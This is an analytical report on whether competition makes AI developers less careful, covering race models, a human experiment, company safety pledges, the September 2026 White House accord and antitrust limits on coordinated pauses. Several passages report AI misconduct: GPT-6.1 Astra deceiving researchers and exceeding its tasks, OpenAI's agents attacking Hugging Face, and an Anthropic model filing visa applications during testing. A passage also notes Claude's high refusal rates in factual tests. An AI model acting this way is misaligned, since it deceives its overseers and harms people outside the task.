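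An agreement might take away models like Kimi, which came close to the best closed models at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Anyone with enough hardware can now run Kimi without asking an American or Chinese company for permission. Criminals can run it too, which is why supporters of limits worry. Howard's argument is most persuasive for models whose abilities defenders have had time to prepare for, and least persuasive for the first model with a dangerous ability.

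Coordination could leave smaller countries with little say in decisions about AI. MIRI's draft would give vetoes only to the United States and China, and an agreed pace among American companies would give other governments no vote. The pursuit of a national lead would not help them either. Under the November chip rule, Brazil and Malaysia need American licences because of a rivalry between two other countries. Power is already somewhat concentrated without a treaty, because a few companies own most of the chips and choose what to release. An agreement could reduce that concentration if it gave smaller states a vote, access to inspectors' findings and a guaranteed supply of computing power, but the main proposals so far offer them little more than the chance to rent computing power under supervision.

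## Does competition make developers less careful?

The case for a treaty or an agreed pace of development assumes that developers take less care when they have close rivals. If they don't, governments could deal with each company separately and worry much less about its competitors. Formal models mostly support the assumption, as long as being first is worth a great deal. The public record is harder to interpret, because companies have both weakened safety promises and held back products while competing intensely.

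### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that economists working on AI races still cite. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

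A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after any disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the less a team gains by cutting corners, because differences in ability are more likely to decide the race.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

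1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team therefore gains εse/μ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(ne), which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. If μ is at least ne, the teams take every precaution and s stays at its maximum of 1.

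The derivation also explains why extra teams make the race more dangerous. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete. But with more teams, each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from the risk it has added to its own AI.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1. The last three columns give the probability of disaster.

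| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen when no capabilities are known | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the danger but don't measure the size of the real danger.

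### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In all three examples, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. To see why, suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That is worth doing unless the leader's safety is as low as Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level to stay in front. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A leader that is far ahead can be more careful, but knowing that the race is close gives teams a reason to cut safety that they wouldn't otherwise have.

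When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. The worst outcomes therefore come when every team is weak, because even the winner has taken large risks.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem against measures such as embedded evaluators, which let companies learn more about each other. The teams in the model learn about capabilities, whereas evaluators would also report on safety practices. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later. Newer models allow such responses, and in them transparency often has the opposite effect.

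### Two kinds of coordination problem

A company's best choice may depend on whether it expects its rivals to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the condition. Let p be the probability that a rival will be careful. Being careful is worthwhile if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is the company's payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. The following numbers are invented to show two versions of the problem.

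| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful (a) | 4 | 4 |
| Only this company careful (b) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival careful (c) | 5 | 3 |
| Neither careful (d) | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. No amount of trust changes this, because being careful would be the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival will be careful, were greater than 2, which is impossible. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. In this game, a company does best by being careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds.

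Inspections that raise p can therefore lead companies to be careful only in the stag hunt, but penalties can change which game the companies are playing. If a government imposed a fine worth 1.5 on every careless company in the first column, c would fall to 3.5 and d to 0.5. A company would then do better by being careful whenever its rival was more likely than not to be careful.

Repeated interaction can have a similar effect, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore think that a single-round model is more likely to make cooperation look too hard than too easy. They make an exception for very rapid progress, which might let one company get far ahead before others could respond. If recursive self-improvement makes progress that fast, companies have less time to build trust by watching each other.

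Some executives have described their situation as a stag hunt. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined, though Anthropic's Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Public remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do if it could secretly get ahead. That choice also depends on how dangerous each company thinks the race is, since a catastrophe that destroys everyone lowers both c and d. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of that danger.

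Other industries also reward speed without always sacrificing safety. Askell and colleagues suggested that drug companies avoid a race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company could pay. But they acknowledged that later entrants to a market sometimes do better than the first, and companies that expected this would have less reason to rush.

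### When rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If either company's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

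The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is roughly the average rate of disaster if both companies race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, because the extra profit from faster progress outweighs the danger to their business.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, a race between them is unstable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

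For example, with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither can achieve this alone, much as in a stag hunt.

The companies in this model care only about profits, so a risk too small to slow them down might still be far too large for the public. They also know how large the risk is, whereas real executives disagree about it. An executive who thinks the risk is low will race even if it is actually in the top range.

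Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that keeps a new model internal can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then continue only if the rival notices soon enough. Most of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 expected companies to keep more of their advanced research systems internal, which would make rivals slower to notice. Evaluators with access to those systems could shorten the delay.

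More transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, slow detection can lead both companies to continue until disaster is certain. But if each has only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first, although even faster detection eventually removes that problem.

### More competitors, and restraint by one company

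In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors increase the danger, as in the 2013 model. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when an industry's resources are spread among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

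In the same work, giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few competitors it can also lower the risk, because companies put some of the extra resources into safety. A cap on compute might therefore reduce safety work as well as slow development, unless it applied only to capabilities research.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, rivals only partly match one company's restraint, so a rule that binds everyone achieves much more.

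In Gan's main example, three companies are advancing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit lengthens the process to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each raised the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability would fall only to 53.6%.

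These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose the assumed speed. The example can therefore show how much a common rule might matter if competition is that strong, but it can't show that competition is that strong. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. This gives some support to advocates of openness, although real companies publish late and keep many findings private.

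Several of the newer models explain how competition affects developers' speed better than they explain how it affects their care. Gan holds each company's safety effort fixed in the main analysis. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at a constant rate whatever the companies do, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption about how fast rivals learn to make AI safe. If competition also led companies to neglect safety research, the danger would be greater than these models suggest.

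### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people, who played in pairs online as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe and advanced one step, or Unsafe and advanced one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

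At the 90% level, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Participants still often chose Unsafe. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data establish.

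Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would harm many others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's, which suggests that the models would make poor substitutes for human participants.

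### What companies have done under pressure

Anthropic has said in writing that its caution depends on its rivals' progress. In late February, the company revised its promise to delay dangerous models, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026). The new promise holds "unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely resembles the version of the 2013 model in which all capabilities are known and a leader can be careful only while it is well ahead. Earlier that month, Amodei had admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

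A weaker promise does not prove that Anthropic tested any model less carefully. By the end of November the company had delayed a training run and adopted its 14-day wait. When Karpf criticised Amodei in September, he described Anthropic as winning the AI race, so this restraint also fits the idea that a developer in the lead can take more care. Alarm at the summer's incidents would explain the restraint equally well, without any role for competition.

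OpenAI provides the best example of a developer being careful despite competition. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

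If competition always overrode caution, OpenAI would probably have released the model. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by withholding it, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Customers also have reasons to avoid a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. A model that worked perfectly for paying customers but put other people at risk would be a harder test. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it signed the White House accord the next day.

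That attack itself is weak evidence about competition. Haste may explain why OpenAI missed some warnings, but the outside investigators' remit did not cover that question.

### Whether safety can spread through competition

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He says that rivals became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits over them. Competition for staff could plausibly have this effect, since more than a thousand employees of frontier companies cared enough about the pace of AI to sign a public statement. But this is an insider's recollection, and Amodei doesn't say how many recruits were involved or which practices changed.

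A Fortune profile of Anthropic has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Businesses have good reasons to pay for a model that follows instructions and protects their data, but less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers, such as safeguards against biological weapons. Some customers may penalise restraint. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, notes that Anthropic's refusal to relax limits on military use led to a contracting dispute with the government and a court fight.

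Safety practices have spread. Leading companies now publish similar safety frameworks, and Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the day Amodei called for them. *Two Anthropics* points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similar frameworks. And Altman made his promise two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the company needed to reassure the public regardless of what Anthropic did.

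Competition for staff and customers seems most likely to spread practices that are visible and easy to adopt. It has done less to spread practices that take time, such as the longer waiting period that Anthropic recommends but will not adopt alone. Amodei now asks for legislation, which suggests that he does not expect a race to the top to be enough. Bueno de Mesquita observes that companies may want common rules partly because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their support for regulation can therefore be both self-interested and good for the public.

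### What data would settle the question

Much of the missing evidence is probably in companies' own records. For each model, researchers would need to know how much staff time and compute went into safety testing, what the tests found, whether managers refused requests for more time, and when managers learned of a rival's launch. They could then compare tests under way when a rival made a surprise release with tests of similar models at quieter times. If testing was regularly cut short after surprise releases, competition would be the most likely cause, because the timing of those releases had nothing to do with the safety of the model being tested.

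Shorter tests can result from better tools as well as from less care, so researchers would also need to count the serious faults found after release. They should record total safety spending as well as its share of the budget, because competition attracts investment and a company might devote a smaller share to safety while spending more on it overall.

Testing Amodei's claim requires different records, showing when each company adopted each practice, why recruits declined offers, and which contracts companies won or lost over safety. His claim would be supported if a practice had spread among companies that hire the same engineers, and had done so well before any government showed interest in requiring it. Regulators would deserve the credit if companies mostly adopted practices just before the law required them.

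Embedded evaluators could collect much of this using the same method at several companies, if the companies let them publish it. A new version of the online experiment would be quicker. It could give some players a rival and have others develop the same technology alone.

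## Do promises between developers hold, and are they legal?

Companies that would all prefer to slow down together still need a reason to trust one another. The promises that frontier developers have made to each other and to governments since 2018 might provide one. Developers have mostly kept their promises to publish documents or set up organisations. Their promises to stop or hold back have rarely come into force, and some have proved easy to rewrite. Competition law also makes some joint promises risky.

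### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains perhaps the most far-reaching promise a developer has made to its rivals. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

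In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race, a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to skimp on safety. OpenAI in effect promised to become such a team if a suitable rival took the lead.

OpenAI alone decides when the promise applies. It judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI has never announced that a competitor met the conditions, and a competitor that believed it had met them could not enforce the clause. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when it was hardest to keep, with AGI perhaps two years away and investors expecting a return.

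### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promised to protect unreleased weights and share information about dangerous capabilities. Because the testing promise covered public releases, a company could keep it without letting outsiders test a model that only its own staff used.

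Sixteen companies made further promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China among them. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

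The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) include a promise to stop, but each company chooses its own limit. They also call for risk assessments before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. A company that skipped the earlier assessments could say they were not appropriate.

Companies could make such wording testable by committing themselves in advance. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that a company announce, before training starts, what capabilities and risks it expects, which internal and external teams will evaluate the model, and what support those teams will have. Outsiders could compare the announcement with what the company did after training and again at release.

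### How well companies have kept these promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

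A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and said little about how, but undisclosed precautions do little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers relied on public statements they could not check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting practices already in use. Most frameworks did not specify which capabilities would lead the company to pause development.

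That omission weakens the promise companies made at Seoul to stop. Those that published frameworks did what they had said they would, but few set a limit clear enough for an outsider to tell when they had crossed it. Stelling and colleagues judged the documents against a demanding standard and did not observe how companies behaved, so a company with a poor framework might still act carefully.

Some companies published their frameworks late. xAI released a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and published it in August. That same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing full details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments. They set no deadline for publishing such details and let companies withhold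 sensitive commercial information, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

Companies can also change the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that developers may update these policies as they learn more about the risks. Developers need this freedom because a test that made sense in 2024 may be useless two years later. But Anthropic used the same freedom to respond to competition in February 2026, when it made a promise to delay dangerous models depend on whether it had a significant lead.

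In Europe, a law now backs some of these promises. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission can fine any developer that breaches the underlying duties in the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Meta must still meet those duties in some other way.

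### Sharing findings and testing rivals' models

The White House commitments required companies to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the first seven companies made the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Our purpose* described the organization as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety".

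In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Experts strongly supported this kind of cooperation in the 2023 survey of good practice. The public cannot easily tell how well the agreement works, because companies share such information in confidence. A useful measure would be how soon the other members learned about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and whether any of them changed their tests as a result.

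OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some safeguards so that its rival could examine the underlying models. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

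Competitors were therefore willing to let each other find and publicise faults, even during a commercial dispute. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

The exercise could not delay either company's launch, because the models were already on sale. Letting other developers scrutinise a model before deployment would be a much greater concession, because a rival would see an unreleased product and a bad result might delay its launch. This was one of the least popular practices in the 2023 survey.

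### The White House accord and its first deadlines

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 had made similar promises before. Microsoft and Amazon, which took part in both the 2023 and 2024 commitments, did not sign. The two-page text is more specific than its predecessors about dangers that arise inside the company. According to Mascellino, the companies' internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training as well as deployment, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord also leaves open that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

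The accord contains no penalties, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). That helps explain its content, since a text that every company will sign will probably go only as far as the least willing company accepts.

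The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the group took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report such behaviour and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

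The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on one. The table lists the deadlines from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that checks how safe its models are |
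| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the new year, but it will be harder to tell what the auditor achieves. The companies have set no deadline for finishing an audit, and each will write its own minimum standards.

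Developers have also not agreed on what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator with wide access, or by paying a firm that helped design its controls to examine a narrow part of them. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

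Promises made in confidence also do little to persuade a rival to wait, because the rival cannot see what the other company agreed to or whether it passed any tests. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the US government test their powerful models (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). A White House order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and in September a group of advocacy organisations had to ask the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Private tests may still alert officials to a dangerous model.

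### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so they depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

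The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was part of the job, and that the company had objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

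Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules they had agreed to. A company has good reason to control some information, since a careless message could help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI was right about these three people, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they are unsure what is allowed.

Companies could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on which subjects staff may discuss without asking permission. The law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients.

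### Where competition law draws the line

Rivals who want to cooperate on safety also have to consider competition law, called antitrust law in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face heavy fines, and customers can sue them for three times their losses. The section applies only to agreements, so Anthropic could decide alone to delay a training run without breaching it.

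American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Sharing safety findings usually doesn't limit competition. If one company tells another how to detect a model that is deceiving its testers, both can still sell what they like, when they like, and their products may improve. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information is technical. The risk grows when companies also share prices, launch dates or plans for future models, which could help them avoid competing.

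An agreement to delay products is much riskier legally. Customers would wait longer for better models because competitors had agreed to hold them back. Courts might see this as an agreement to limit output, one of the kinds they treat most severely.

Authorities have twice taken action against carmakers over agreements about technology instead of prices. In 1969 the US government sued the main American manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to slow the development and installation of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Those agreements made cars dirtier, whereas an AI pause would be meant to make models safer. But the cases still show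 that companies can break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology.

Developers who agree to slow down for safety reasons may still be breaking US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a professional society could not justify banning its engineers from competing on price by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers would be making a similar argument if they told a judge that they had to slow down because racing was unsafe.

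Developers would have a better legal case if they agreed on a safety standard than if they agreed not to release models before a set date. Industries often set joint standards, and courts can accept them when they rest on objective technical judgement and improve what customers buy. If developers agreed not to release a model until it passed a safety test, each could still launch as soon as its own model was ready. A fixed waiting period for every new model, safe or not, would be harder to defend.

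EU law is similar but has a written exception. Competitors may make an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow for some benefits that reach society as a whole, provided the affected consumers are among those who gain. A lower risk of catastrophe would benefit AI customers along with everyone else. The companies would still have to show that the risk was real and that nothing less restrictive would reduce it.

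Competition authorities have mostly worried about too much cooperation in AI. In a joint statement in July 2024, the US, UK and EU authorities warned that arrangements between major AI companies could strengthen those companies' market power. They offered no special treatment for safety agreements.

### What a government can permit

A president's encouragement does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although the companies said that federal officials had known and approved. The court held that such approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The same reasoning would apply to any agreement on the pace of development that developers reached with White House approval. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman sits on the task force, which may make a federal case less likely for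 now, but state attorneys general, private customers or a later administration could still sue.

Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not protect them from private lawsuits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved and supervised by the government for national defence can use that as a defence in an antitrust case. Officials used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. To apply it to AI, they would have to find that national defence is under threat, and the executive branch would control what the companies agreed.

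Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for specified safety agreements, or set the pace by law. If a law required every developer to wait 60 days, as Amodei's November principles might require, the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. American law already lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, even if it would reduce competition between them.

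This helps explain why Amodei asked for government support in September while Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption. Altman was talking mainly about safety standards and independent evaluators, which companies can adopt separately or through ordinary standard-setting. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, which carry the greatest legal risk. The Trump administration has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the accord (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But if the companies agreed to slow down together without legislation, they would be exposed to that legal risk.

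### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) shows how much depends on the legal form of a promise. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The developer notifies the others, which pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
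5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose one company finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It stops training the model and alerts its competitors, and those building similar models stop too. They resume when each has safeguards that prevent its model from giving such help. Because its competitors also stop, the company that found the problem does not fall behind by reporting it, so it has less reason to keep quiet.

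Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The right-hand column of the table applies the legal principles above.

| Version | Why developers pause | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each company decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | They have agreed with each other to do so | High |
| Mutual auditor | They have all hired the same auditor, which can require a pause | Uncertain |
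| Mandatory | The law requires it | Low |

Using a shared auditor may not avoid the legal problem, even though each company signs a contract only with the auditor. Courts can find a conspiracy where competitors coordinate through a common partner, especially if each joins on the understanding that the others will. The legal risk would be lower if the auditor applied published tests to each model separately and did not pass on commercial plans.

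The scheme also gives companies a reason to prefer easy tests, since a failure would stop everyone's work. A company with a weaker model might have nothing to pause, so it could keep training until it reached the same danger point and caught up with the leader. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about safety, but the leading company would have to agree to it.

OpenAI took something like the first two steps in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Its rivals had no obligation to check their own models for the same faults or to wait while OpenAI fixed them.

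### Which promises companies kept

Companies have most reliably kept promises that they could fulfill on their own, by a set date, and where outsiders could see the result. They founded the Frontier Model Forum within days, and most of the leading American developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, but neither step required them to give up a product.

A specific promise can still fail. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI was dividing its computing power, and OpenAI could not use the chips it gave the team for products.

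Part of this pattern may come from what researchers can observe. In a study of public documents, a company would get little credit for quietly spending more on security than it promised, and might escape blame for spending less. Inspectors with access to internal records could correct both errors.

Whether a promise holds probably depends as much on its cost as on its visibility. Anthropic let a competitor test its released models but will not adopt a 60-day wait unless others do. The six signatories of the accord can all hire an auditor by 31 December without losing customers. Keeping their promise will become expensive if an auditor objects to a model shortly before its launch and a rival's model is ready for sale.

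## Could an agreement be verified?

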